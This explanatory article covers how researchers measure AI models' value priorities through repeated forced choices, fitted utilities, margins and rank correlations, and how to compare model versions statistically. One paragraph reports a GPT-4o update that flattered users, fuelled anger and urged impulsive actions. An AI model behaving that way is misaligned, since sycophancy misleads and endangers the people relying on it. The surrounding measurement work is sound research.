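# Utility margins and rank order as evidence of shifting value priorities in AI models

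## Value priorities, forced choices and model versions

In AI research, a value priority is a model's tendency to favour one value over another when the two conflict. The models discussed here are language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Users often make requests that bring two values into conflict. *Constitutional Value Potentials* (Che and Wu, 2026) illustrates a conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness with a user who wants to remove a wasp nest without paying a professional. Full instructions would be helpful, but a refusal would be safer. Developers publish documents on how models should resolve such conflicts, and researchers measure how models actually resolve them.

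A model can endorse honesty and privacy equally until it has to give up one for the other. In *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) therefore treat a priority as a relative ordering that only a trade-off can reveal. They gave ten models a standard questionnaire on human values and then a set of concrete dilemmas. From the questionnaire to the dilemmas, benevolence and tradition gained priority in all ten models, while power and conformity lost priority in nine. A single value can shift much more. In *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) used LitmusValues to rank 16 values, and two models placed privacy 14th when asked directly but first when they had to choose an action.

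The sentence "this model puts honesty above privacy" summarizes many of the model's choices. It makes no claim about inner experience, just as "this chess program prefers bishops to knights" describes only the program's moves. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, define preferences as dispositions to choose one thing over another, partly to avoid the question of whether AI systems are conscious or feel pleasure. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, make an even weaker claim, that a model behaves *as if* its choices came from preference orderings, and leave open what mechanism produces the choices.

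The shorthand also omits which questions the models were asked. Zhang and colleagues told models to argue as one party to a dilemma, such as a security official defending mass surveillance or a civil-rights activist opposing it. They scored ten values in each of ten models, and in 93 of the 100 combinations the value scored higher than in the neutral condition when the role favoured it and lower when the role opposed it. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) similarly concludes from the wider literature that models do show structured priorities, but that these depend on the method of asking. A model's priorities are always relative to a set of questions, so comparing two models requires asking both the same questions.

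### One forced choice, asked 100 times

A forced choice is a question that makes the model pick one of two options. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) uses a template in which the model reads descriptions of two states of the world, labeled A and B, and is told to respond with only the letter of the one it would prefer.

The options can also be actions. In one invented case, a man whose dog died while he was in hospital for heart surgery asks a chatbot whether the dog suffered. The vet's report makes clear that it did, but his doctors want him to avoid shocks for another week. The model can favour honesty by telling him that the dog suffered (option A) or harm prevention by telling him that it died peacefully (option B).

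A single answer is weak evidence because a language model's output is normally random. The model assigns a probability to every possible next fragment of text and samples from those probabilities, so the same question can get an A one time and a B the next. Researchers therefore repeat the question many times. Suppose a researcher asks the question about the dog 100 times, listing the honest option first in 50 trials and second in the other 50. The model picks honesty 41 times in the first batch and 28 times in the second, for a total of 69. The choice probability is the share of repeated forced choices in which the model picks a given option, so here it is 69% for honesty.

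The difference between 41 and 28 is why researchers swap the order of the options. A researcher who always listed honesty first would have reported 82%. Models often choose an option because of its position, and Wang and colleagues found a large bias of this kind in several of the 20 models they tested. Mazeika and colleagues swap the two options and pool the counts. Chawla and colleagues also vary the wording of the question in four ways and give the options random labels, in case a model tends to choose the option labelled A.

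A single dilemma about a dying dog covers only one case of honesty, so researchers write many dilemmas that set the same two values against each other and pool the answers. The result is an average that would change with a different set of dilemmas.

### From counts to an order, a utility and a margin

With privacy added as a third value, the pooled counts might show that the model picks honesty over harm prevention 69% of the time, harm prevention over privacy 60%, and honesty over privacy 77%. The rank order is then honesty, harm prevention, privacy. This order shows which value wins each pairing, but not how often.

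To preserve information about how often a model chooses one value over another, researchers borrow the idea of utility from economics. They give each value a number, called its fitted utility, so that the differences between the numbers reproduce the choice probabilities. In the example, the fitted utilities could be 1.2 for honesty, 0.4 for harm prevention and 0 for privacy. The zero is arbitrary. Adding 10 to all three numbers would leave the probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on the differences.

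The margin between two values is the difference in their utilities, measured in log-odds. Honesty has a margin of 0.8 over harm prevention, which has a margin of 0.4 over privacy. The 0.8 margin corresponds to a choice probability of 69%, because odds of 69 to 31 are about 2.2 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 2.2 is roughly 0.8. A margin of zero corresponds to an even split, and a negative margin means that the other value is chosen more often. The two margins add up to 1.2, which corresponds to 77%, the share of choices in which honesty was preferred to privacy. The three counts agree perfectly because the example was built that way. Real choices are less consistent, and Chawla and colleagues found models that prefer one item to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first.

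A margin here is the difference between two values' scores, calculated only from the model's choices. Che and Wu's "priority margin" is also a difference between two values' scores, but they calculate it from the model's internal activations, the numbers passing through the network as it processes a request.

### What counts as a version

Versions of a model are systems that share a lineage or a name but may answer the same questions differently. Some are never released. Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training, and researchers can give each one the same test. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) did this in *Value Drifts* with small Llama and Qwen models, judging the stance of free-text answers instead of forcing a choice. In one Llama model they trained on real chatbot conversations, the probability of a neutral stance on immigration rose by 38 percentage points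 and was close to its peak after 9% of the training steps.

A fine-tuned copy is an existing model trained further on a chosen set of examples. Bhatia and colleagues fine-tuned the same Llama model on a different dataset, a synthetic collection of instructions and answers. This time neutrality barely changed and support for immigration rose by 15 points, so the two copies of the model had visibly different leanings.

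Changes made under an existing model name are much less visible than new releases, such as OpenAI's move from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.6 Sol. Most businesses never hold a copy of the model they use. They send a request with the model's name to a provider's computers and get text back. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) distinguishes two things that can happen while the name stays the same. In "version drift", the model stays the same but the provider delivers it differently. For instance, Anthropic redeployed Fable 5 on 1 July 2026 with a new safety filter and unchanged weights (the learned numbers that make up the model). In "product drift", the name comes to refer to a different model. Since 8 October 2026, Google has automatically routed requests for gemini-3.7-flash to gemini-3.8-flash, so customers who never changed the name in their software now get answers from the successor.

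Sometimes a change of this sort bears directly on values. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o completed on 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. The company had shipped five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, all under the same name. It had not announced this one in advance, since it expected the effect to be subtle. None of its pre-release evaluations specifically tracked sycophancy.

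In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) queried 189 served models every hour for more than four months to detect changes. They flagged 37 suspected changes across 29 models and 7 providers, but none in the 19 OpenAI models they tracked. All but three involved open-weight models, which users might reasonably expect to stay the same because their files are public. When the team asked about some of the earlier cases, two providers declined to give details, though one said it makes changes regularly. The method compares the probabilities of the first token of output, so it reacts to new hardware as readily as to new training, and the 37 cases are therefore not a count of changed values.

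Customers are unlikely to notice these changes unaided. A service's uptime and speed can look healthy while the model behind it changes, as Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) observe in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*. Providers alter models for safety, cost or infrastructure reasons, often without notice, according to *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026).

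Auditors compare versions because an audit describes what a model name returned on a certain day, and people go on relying on it. New York City, for example, accepts a bias audit of a hiring tool as evidence for up to a year. Facchini tested the same dated version of GPT-4.1 in September 2025 and again in September 2026, asking it to decide how much to invest in a start-up. The prompts were identical to the last byte on both dates, and the founders differed only in name, pronouns and university. Founders from elite universities got more money both times, but their average advantage fell from about €17,000 to about €13,000, or from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations.

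A joint test of nine effects, covering gender and origin as well as education, showed that the overall pattern had changed (p = 0.005), but the fall in the elite advantage alone did not pass the stricter of Facchini's two tests. A premium for elite degrees is also a bias, not a value priority in the sense used here. Still, the case illustrates a difficulty in comparing versions, because the direction of the effect stayed the same while its size apparently changed.

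### The same order, a smaller margin

A model might choose honesty over harm prevention in 69% of cases, then in only 52% when a researcher repeats the identical questions after the provider updates it. Honesty still comes out ahead, and if the other pairings have also kept their winners, a report that lists only the ranking would show no change. Yet the margin has fallen from 0.80 to 0.08. This raises the questions of whether the model's priority has changed and whether that matters.

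It could matter a good deal to the people using the model. Chawla and colleagues point out that a user receives one sampled answer and never sees the average. If the test results carried over to ordinary use, which is a large assumption, about 310 of every 1,000 people in situations like that of the man with the dog would have heard the comforting falsehood before the update, and about 480 after it.

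Several changes in the model could explain this result. The update may have lowered the priority of honesty relative to harm prevention in particular, in which case another update of the same kind could put harm prevention above honesty. Or it may have made the model less decisive about everything, shrinking the gap between harm prevention and privacy in the same proportion. The model may also have started to pick letters more or less at random whenever a dilemma is unpleasant, in which case the 52% is weak evidence of how it ranks honesty. If the figure comes from 100 answers, even the claim that honesty still ranks above harm prevention is uncertain, since a model that slightly favours harm prevention would quite often choose honesty 52 or more times.

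## What rank correlations record and what they leave out

Researchers usually summarize the agreement between two rankings of the same values with one number, a rank correlation. It is 1 when the two orders are identical, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and close to 0 when they are largely unrelated. The two standard measures are Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau.

Rho starts from how far each value has moved. Number the values in each ranking from 1 at the top to n at the bottom, and let d be the difference between a value's two positions. If there are no ties,

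$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Tau starts from pairs of values, of which a list of n contains n(n−1)/2. A pair is concordant if the same value ranks higher in both lists, and discordant if the two values have changed places. With $n_c$ concordant and $n_d$ discordant pairs, and again no ties,

$$\tau = \frac{n_c - n_d}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Suppose two neighbours swap places in a list of five. Each moves one position, so the squared differences add up to 2, and rho is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. Nine of the ten pairs are concordant and one is discordant, so tau is 8/10 = 0.8. Rho squares the distances, so long moves lower it disproportionately. If the top value drops to the bottom and the other four each move up a place, tau falls to 0.2 but rho falls to 0.

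Neither formula contains the utilities. *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation* (2025) defines tau from scores but uses only the signs of their differences. If two items have scores x₁ and x₂ in one list and y₁ and y₂ in the other, the pair is concordant when (x₁ − x₂)(y₁ − y₂) is greater than zero. Doubling all the scores, adding 10 to them or cubing them doesn't change these signs, and neither does any other transformation that keeps the scores in the same order. Such a transformation also leaves every value's rank unchanged, so rho stays the same too.

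A model with utilities of 0.04, 0.03, 0.02, 0.01 and 0 would choose its top value over its bottom value 51% of the time, barely more often than chance. Another model could rank the values in the same order but choose the top one over the bottom one 99% of the time, and the rank correlation between the two models would still be 1.

### One model in four versions

A hypothetical model has fitted utilities for five values. Version A is the original. Version B halves every utility. Version C lowers only honesty's utility, leaving it just 0.1 above harm prevention. Version D lowers honesty's utility by a further 0.2, so the two values swap ranks.

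| Value | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Harm prevention | 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Privacy | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Autonomy | −0.8 | −0.4 | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| Creativity | −3.0 | −1.5 | −3.0 | −3.0 |

The next table gives the margins between values ranked next to each other in version A, with choice probabilities in brackets, and each version's rank correlations with A.

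| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty over harm prevention | 0.8 (69%) | 0.4 (60%) | 0.1 (52%) | −0.1 (48%) |
| Harm prevention over privacy | 0.6 (65%) | 0.3 (57%) | 0.6 (65%) | 0.6 (65%) |
| Privacy over autonomy | 1.4 (80%) | 0.7 (67%) | 1.4 (80%) | 1.4 (80%) |
| Autonomy over creativity | 2.2 (90%) | 1.1 (75%) | 2.2 (90%) | 2.2 (90%) |
| Spearman's rho with A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
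| Kendall's tau with A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |

In version D, honesty sits between harm prevention and privacy, with a margin of 0.5 over privacy (62%).

Both rank correlations are still 1, even though version B's choices are closer to an even split on every pair. For example, the original model chose autonomy over creativity nine times in ten, and version B did so three times in four.

From A to C, the margin between honesty and harm prevention falls by 0.7, but both correlations again stay at 1. In 1,000 choices between the two values, the model would pick honesty about 690 times before the change and 525 times after it. The model also picks honesty less often over each of the other three values. For example, the share of choices in which it picks honesty over privacy falls from 80% to 67%.

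From C to D, the same margin falls by only 0.2, and the model picks honesty about 475 times in 1,000 instead of 525. This time rho drops to 0.9 and tau to 0.8. Someone who saw only the correlations would conclude that the model changed between C and D but not between A and C, although the earlier change was more than three times as large.

The jump is unavoidable with so few values. In a list of five without ties, rho cannot lie between 0.9 and 1, and tau cannot lie between 0.8 and 1. A researcher could make the jump smaller by counting honesty and harm prevention in version C as tied, because a margin of 0.1 is too small to trust. With the usual corrections for ties, rho would be 0.97 and tau 0.95. But the correlations would then first drop when the margin reached the cut-off for a tie, so a margin that fell from 2.2 to just above the cut-off would still leave both at 1.

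Trivial swaps also happen in real data. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) compares rankings of the same language models under two ways of tuning them. On one benchmark, only mobilebert and electra-small changed places. Their average scores differed by 0.30%, while scores typically varied by 1.34% from one run to the next, so the swap could easily have been chance. Rho was 0.976 and tau 0.929, the values that any single swap of neighbours produces in a list of eight, however far apart their scores are.

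Kendall's tau also treats every mismatch equally, whether it is among the top items or the bottom ones, as *Enforcing Katz and PageRank Centrality Measures in Complex Networks* (2024) points out. If autonomy and creativity had changed places instead of honesty and harm prevention, tau would still have been 0.8, even though that swap would have required a margin of 2.2 to close and most people would care less about it.

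### High correlations in longer lists

A single move changes rho less when the list is longer. If the top two of the 16 values in LitmusValues swapped and nothing else changed, rho would be 0.997. Chiu and colleagues found that privacy moved from 14th place to first. If the other 13 values involved each slipped one place, a move that large would still leave rho at 0.73, which many researchers would describe as a strong correlation.

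In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) measured how much a model's rankings change when it answers the same questions in different settings. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct chose between pairs of countries, judging, for example, which has better vibes or a higher life expectancy. It did so while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a vlog script, or with no such task. The study ranked countries instead of values and compared settings instead of model versions, but the correlations are calculated the same way.

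When the researchers only reworded the instructions, the rankings of 15 countries had an average rho of 0.985 with the originals. Countries moved about a third of a place on average, though one moved four places. Between settings, the average rho was still high, at 0.924, even though on the subjective questions countries moved a full place on average and some moved six. If one country in a list of 15 overtakes six others and the rest keep their order, rho is 0.925.

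A second experiment in the same study covered 50 outcomes and five models. Rankings from different settings had an average rho of 0.96, yet about 61% of the outcomes changed rank by a statistically significant amount between at least two settings. The outcomes ranged from nuclear war to a cure for Alzheimer's disease, and hardly any change of setting would bring those two close together. Such large differences keep the correlation high even when the outcomes in between change order. Among just the 14 outcomes about saving or extending human lives, rho was 0.42 between the two settings that agreed least for the model Qwen3-30B.

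A rho of 0.96 is hard to interpret unless you know how long the list is and how widely its items are spread. A researcher who wants to know about honesty and harm prevention learns little from a correlation that also covers a dozen values nobody expected to move.

### Order and level in the psychology of values

Psychologists who study people's values faced a similar problem before anyone tested language models. They distinguish rank-order stability (whether people keep their positions relative to one another) from mean-level change (whether the group's average rises or falls). *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, which draws on two German panel studies, reports the correlations and the averages separately.

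Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022), in *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, followed 1,599 people in the Netherlands for 12 years. They note that rank-order stability does not show the direction or scope of a change. Of the nine values in the study, stimulation, the desire for novelty and excitement, was the one on which Millennials best kept their order relative to each other (rho = 0.43). Its importance to them also changed the most, falling by roughly half a point over the 12 years in the fitted growth curves, relative to each person's average across all values. The rank correlation does not show this decline because many Millennials shared it.

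Averages, conversely, can miss changes in rank order. *Large Language Models as Superpositions of Cultural Perspectives* (2023) gives the example of a population in which benevolence becomes more important to half the people and less important to the other half. The average may stay the same, but the ranking of people by how much they value benevolence changes drastically.

Comparing two versions of one model corresponds most closely to a third measure, the stability of the order of values within one person. Leijen and colleagues also calculated this, and found an average rho of 0.61 over the 12 years. *Stick to your Role!* (Kovač, Portelas and colleagues, 2024) measured both kinds of stability in language models. It illustrates the comparison between people with the question of whether Jack always values tradition more than Jane does, and the comparison within a person with whether Jack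 always values tradition more than benevolence. The two kinds of stability can differ a lot. Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct scored 0.84 for the stability of its own order of values across conversation topics, but when it played Tolkien characters, the stability of the characters' order relative to one another was only 0.43.

Both of these figures are correlations, though, so neither shows the size of a change. Psychologists address this by reporting levels as well, but that only partly works for forced choices. A person can rate every value higher than last year, but when a model has to pick one of two values, each gain for one is a loss for the other. The nearest equivalent of a level is therefore the margin.

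The missing level can matter a great deal for other kinds of measurement. Zhou (2026), in *Preference Is Not Intervention*, studied how much a retrieved document helps or harms a model's answer. Zhou gives the example of two models that rank six documents identically, for a rho of 1, but disagree on whether two of the documents help. The experiments compared nine models in pairs, and when a document affected both models in a pair, they disagreed on whether it helped or harmed in a third of cases. Fitted utilities of values have no natural zero, so a comparison of values loses nothing here. A study that simulates survey answers can lose a lot, because if a model shifted every respondent one step towards "agree", their order would stay the same but the predicted result would be wrong. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) therefore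 warns that Spearman's rho does not measure absolute agreement.

### The case for ranks

The most practical reason to use rank correlations is that ranks need no common unit. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (Poole and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) compared people's answers to a values questionnaire with the values expressed in advice that a language model wrote to suit them. Both sets of scores ran from 1 to 6, but a 5 from a person describing herself and a 5 from software rating a paragraph are hardly the same quantity. It is much easier to defend the claim that the person's top value should also be the most prominent one in the advice.

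Advice that strongly expresses the person's top value and barely touches on the others gets the same rho as advice in which the differences are slight but in the same order. Poole and Jahanbakhsh therefore added the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are. In their experiment, the two measures put all eight conditions in the same order, from the best method (rho 0.522, divergence 0.126) down to the unmodified model (0.131 and 0.176). Ranks can be enough to determine which method works best on average.

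Ranks also resist outliers. Suppose an update makes version A choose creativity over autonomy 1% of the time instead of 10%. The margin between the two values would more than double, from 2.2 to 4.6, even though only nine choices in a hundred changed. Creativity would still rank last. *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) uses Spearman's rho to guard against outliers. Its main results are Pearson correlations, which use the scores themselves and can be inflated by a few extreme points. Spearman's rho gave similar figures in all four subject areas.

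Finally, a poor choice of fitting model usually doesn't change the order. A researcher has to assume some curve to convert choice probabilities into utilities. The log-odds used here come from a logistic curve, while Mazeika and colleagues and Trhlik and colleagues assumed normally distributed utilities. In version A, the margin between autonomy and creativity is 3.7 times the margin between harm prevention and privacy in log-odds, but 3.4 times if the same percentages are converted with a normal curve. The order of the five values is the same either way, because both curves give the higher utility to the value that wins more than half the choices.

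This robustness has limits, because two fitting methods can disagree about which of two close values comes first when a model's choices are inconsistent. Rho and tau are useful for checking whether the methods disagree. *Some Notes on the Similarity of Priority Vectors* (2022) applies them to rankings that two methods derive from the same inconsistent comparisons.

### Why Pearson's correlation does not solve the problem

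An obvious response is to correlate the utilities themselves. Pearson's r does this, and Spearman's rho is simply Pearson's r applied to positions. For utilities x in one version and y in the other, with averages x̄ and ȳ,

$$r = \frac{\sum (x-\bar{x})(y-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum (x-\bar{x})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum (y-\bar{y})^2}}$$

This is an improvement for versions C and D. The correlation with A is 0.990 for C and 0.982 for D, so it falls gradually and is lower for the version that changed more. But the drops are small, mainly because creativity is so far below everything else. Without creativity in the test, the same fall in honesty would have given version C a correlation of 0.967.

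For version B, Pearson's r is exactly 1. Halving every y halves both the numerator and the second square root in the denominator, so the two changes cancel. The same happens with any common scale change, which multiplies all margins by the same positive factor. In a plot of B's utilities against A's, the five points lie exactly on a line with a slope of 0.5. Pearson's r measures how closely the points follow a line, however steep it is, so the halving affects the slope but not r.

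## Estimating utility margins and their uncertainty

Correlations don't change when all the gaps between values shrink by the same proportion, so a researcher who cares about the gaps has to estimate the margins directly. The models' answers are partly random, so the researcher also has to estimate how far off each margin could be.

### Fitting a Bradley–Terry model

The most common tool is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952 and also underlies many chatbot leaderboards. It gives each value $i$ a utility $u_i$ and assumes that the probability of choosing $i$ over $j$ depends only on the difference between their utilities:

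$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(u_i-u_j)}}$$

The log-odds of this probability are simply $u_i - u_j$, the margin.

A computer finds the utilities by maximum likelihood, which means searching for the numbers that would have made the observed choices most probable. If the model chose $i$ over $j$ a total of $w_{ij}$ times, the quantity to maximize is

$$\ell = \sum_{i \neq j} w_{ij}\,\log P(i \succ j)$$

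At the maximum of the likelihood, each value's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. In the earlier example with three values, honesty won 69 of 100 choices against harm prevention and 77 of 100 against privacy, for a total of 146 wins. Utilities of 1.2, 0.4 and 0 predict 145.9 wins for honesty, and the difference is due to rounding.

Because the zero is arbitrary, researchers have to pick a reference. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, analysed votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people judge which of two chatbots gave the better answer. They set the score of one chatbot, Mixtral-8x7B, to 0, while the site gives it 1,114 points. This choice doesn't affect the margins, but it does affect the errors reported with the scores. The reference has no error, and the error of every other score is the error of its margin over the reference.

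Many researchers add a term, $b$, for position. If the model favours whichever option comes first, the log-odds of choosing $i$ are $u_i - u_j + b$ when $i$ comes first and $u_i - u_j - b$ when it comes second. In the dilemma about the dog, the model picked honesty 41 times out of 50 when it came first and 28 times out of 50 when it came second, which gives log-odds of 1.52 and 0.24. The margin is their average, 0.88, and $b$ is half their difference, 0.64.

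This is slightly more than the 0.80 from pooling the two batches. The logistic curve flattens towards its ends, so putting honesty first raises its share by less than putting it second lowers it. With a stronger position preference, pooling distorts the margin much more. If $b$ rose to 2 and the underlying margin stayed at 0.88, the model would pick honesty in 60% of trials overall, and the pooled margin would be 0.39. An update that only strengthened the model's preference for the letter A would then appear to halve the margin.

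Mazeika and colleagues nevertheless pool the two orders, because they regard "always pick A" as how a model expresses indifference when forced to choose. In support, they found that averaging over both orders made the fitted utilities better at predicting new choices. The same kind of term can absorb other influences. In the LessWrong post *brief explorations in llm value rankings*, Tim added one to a Bradley–Terry model for questions whose wording favours one of the two values.

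Unanimous answers can prevent the method from finding a finite margin. If a model picks honesty over creativity 100 times out of 100, and creativity never beats any other value either, a larger margin always fits slightly better, so the estimate grows without limit. Researchers prevent this with regularisation, which favours smaller margins. One simple form adds half a choice to each side, so 100 to 0 becomes 100.5 to 0.5 and the margin comes out at 5.3. With only ten choices, all for honesty, the same correction gives 3.0. Another form subtracts a penalty that grows with the squared utilities, and it also shrinks margins more when there are fewer data. A version can therefore seem to have smaller margins only because it answered fewer questions, so comparing two versions requires the same penalty and the same number of choices for both.

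Some projects publish the result in Elo points, the unit of chess ratings. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Values Dashboard*, a website that ranks people, companies and countries by how much AI models favour them, uses the conversion

$$\text{Elo} = 1500 + \frac{400\,u}{\ln 10}$$

A gap of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, so one unit of log-odds is about 174 points. Honesty's margin of 0.8 would be 139 points, and a margin of 0.1 would be 17.

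### The Thurstonian model in *Utility Engineering*

In a Thurstonian model, the utility of an option is different each time the question comes up, and the model picks whichever option happens to have the higher utility at that moment. Mazeika and colleagues gave each outcome $x$ its own mean $\mu_x$ and its own variance $\sigma_x^2$, with normally distributed and independent utilities. The probability of choosing $x$ over $y$ is then the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below

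$$z = \frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}$$

When each option has its own variance, the margin depends on the variances as well as the difference between the means. If the means are 1 apart and the variances add up to 4, dividing the difference by the square root of the summed variances gives 0.5. The choice probability is then 69%, a margin of 0.81 in log-odds. With the same means but variances that add up to 16, the probability falls to 60% and the margin to 0.40. The unit of utility is also arbitrary, since doubling every mean and every standard deviation leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

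Mazeika and colleagues applied this model to 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid striking the Earth, and tested 23 language models. Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 pairs, too many to ask about, so the team began with a random selection in which every outcome appeared equally often. They fitted the utilities, then chose new pairs whose fitted means were close together and whose outcomes had appeared in few comparisons. They added the answers, refitted and repeated. For the same number of questions, this method predicted the models' choices more accurately than picking pairs at random. It also asks mostly about outcomes with similar utilities, where a reordering is most likely, so most of the wide gaps are inferred without a direct comparison.

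In most experiments, they gave the model each prompt ten times at temperature 1.0, the default amount of randomness. For the two models they checked, the fitted means at different temperatures were almost perfectly correlated (r > 0.99). But r stays the same when all the means are scaled by the same factor, so a higher temperature could still have shrunk all the margins. Changing the number of repetitions affected the means more, at least for GPT-4o.

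To test the fit, Mazeika and colleagues set some pairs aside and checked whether the utilities predicted the model's choices within those pairs. Accuracy rose with the size of the model, which is their main evidence that larger models have coherent preferences. However, they reduced both the predictions and the observed choices to a winner and a loser before scoring. Halving every margin would not change the predicted winners or the score, so the test is good for checking the order of the utilities but poor for checking the size of the margins.

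Tim's check has a related limitation. He fitted 50 Bradley–Terry models, each to a random 90% of the questions, and used each one to predict the other 10%. Accuracy ranged from 62.4% for o4-mini to 88.1% for Grok-4. The low figure for o4-mini might mean that a single set of utilities describes it badly, or that its margins are small. If every true margin were 0.4, even perfect utilities would predict only 60% of single answers. A better check for margins is to take the held-out pairs where the favourite's predicted probability is near, say, 70% and see whether the model picks the favourite about 70% of the time.

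### Direct and implied margins

The counts in the three-value example are perfectly consistent with each other. If the model had picked honesty over privacy 65 times in 100 instead of 77, with the other two counts unchanged, they would not be. Honesty's direct margin over harm prevention would still be 0.80, because a direct margin uses only the choices between the two values in question. But the Bradley–Terry fit uses all three counts, so its implied margin would fall from 0.80 to 0.60.

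With 100 choices per pair, a mismatch this large would occur by chance about one time in ten even if the Bradley–Terry model were exactly right. If the mismatch persisted with far more data, it would more likely mean that the choices can't be described by assigning each value a single utility.

For some pairs of values, an implied margin is the only estimate available. Tim's data consisted of 43,960 questions about 3,302 values, enough to cover at most 0.8% of the possible pairs. When the model fits, implied margins are also more precise than direct ones, because they draw on more answers. The implied margin between honesty and harm prevention uses direct comparisons of the two and also comparisons of each with privacy. The errors in the two privacy comparisons add up, but including them still reduces the total error. In the original example, the standard error (the typical distance between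 an estimate and the true figure) is 0.22 for the direct margin and 0.18 for the implied one.

The standard error of an implied margin can't be calculated from the two values' separate errors alone. It also depends on their covariance, which measures how far the two estimates tend to err in the same direction:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat u_i - \hat u_j) = \mathrm{Var}(\hat u_i) + \mathrm{Var}(\hat u_j) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(\hat u_i, \hat u_j)$$

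With privacy as the zero point, the standard errors are 0.19 for honesty and 0.17 for harm prevention. Combining them without the covariance gives a standard error of 0.25 for the margin, instead of the correct 0.18. If the software set the average utility to zero instead, the covariance would be negative, and ignoring it would make the margin's standard error too small. Comparing two published error bars by eye is therefore unreliable.

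### How many choices a margin needs

For a direct margin, the standard error has a simple formula. With $n$ independent choices and a choice probability $p$,

$$SE = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}}$$

Honesty's margin over harm prevention falls from 0.8 in version A to 0.1 in version C. If a researcher collects 400 choices between the two values from each version, the margin's standard error is 0.108 for A and 0.100 for C. Because the samples are separate, the standard error of the 0.7 fall is the square root of the sum of the two squared errors, or 0.147. The fall is about 4.7 standard errors from zero, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

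The remaining lead of 0.1 is one standard error from zero. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.1 to 0.3, so the data are compatible with a tie or a small lead for harm prevention. If the true margin is 0.1, harm prevention will come first in about one in six runs of this size. The 400 choices are therefore enough to show that the margin fell, but not to show which value is now ahead.

A researcher needs enough choices to detect a real lead reliably. The usual standard is 80% power, which means a two-sided test at the 5% level would detect the lead in 80% of repetitions. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, notes that this requires an effect of 2.8 standard errors. Solving for $n$ gives the following figures.

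| True margin | Choice probability | Choices needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 69% | about 60 |
| 0.4 | 60% | about 200 |
| 0.2 | 55% | about 800 |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | about 3,100 |
| 0.05 | 51.2% | about 12,500 |

Halving the margin roughly quadruples the number of choices needed to detect it. Requiring 90% power makes the smallest detectable effect 1.16 times larger, so confirming a lead of 0.1 then takes about 4,200 choices. Detecting a change between versions takes more choices than detecting a lead of the same size, because the margin estimates for both versions are uncertain. Detecting a fall from 0.8 to 0.4, as in version B, takes about 430 choices per version. Detecting that C and D have swapped places, a shift of 0.2, takes about 1,600.

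Collecting a fixed number of choices wastes effort when one value is clearly ahead. *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Kidambi and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that can stop at any point without raising the risk of error above a chosen limit. It works like a pair of gamblers betting on different winners. For a 5% limit, the test stops when either has multiplied the initial stake by 20. With well-chosen bets, the paper's formula implies that the test needs roughly 40 answers when the true choice probability is 69%, but about 2,400 when it is 52.5%. In the paper's experiments on ranking language models, a fuller method that also selected the most informative prompts used about 7–22% of the full evaluation budget.

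Checking an ordinary confidence interval after every batch and stopping once it excludes zero lacks this protection and produces false leads too often. Even a valid early stopping rule is better for determining ranks than for estimating margins. The researchers wanted to identify the winner, not estimate how often it wins, and stopping as soon as one side is far enough ahead tends to exaggerate its lead.

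### Very large margins

Wide utility gaps are measured less precisely than narrow ones, even though the winner is clear. The standard error of the gap grows as $p$ approaches 1, because $p(1-p)$ shrinks. With 400 choices, the standard error is 0.10 near an even split, 0.17 at 90% and 0.50 at 99%.

When a model picks the preferred value in 99% of 400 attempts, the estimated margin depends on the four answers that went the other way. The margin is 4.6, with a 95% interval from about 3.6 to 5.9. Two fewer losses would raise it to 5.3. This 0.7 increase is the same size as the fall between A and C, which took 66 changed answers. If the model never picks the losing value in 400 attempts, a researcher can conclude only that the margin is probably above 4.9.

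In Tim's post, Grok-4 has a utility of 3.69 for "dramatic craft" and −3.41 for "narrative restraint", a margin of 7.10 that corresponds to about one exception in 1,200 choices. Each value appears in the questions only about 27 times on average, so this estimate depends heavily on the shape of the logistic curve. If the margin fell to 6 after an update, that would be weak evidence of any change. A fall from 0.8 to 0.1 would be much better evidence, even though it is smaller.

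### Paraphrases and repeated questions

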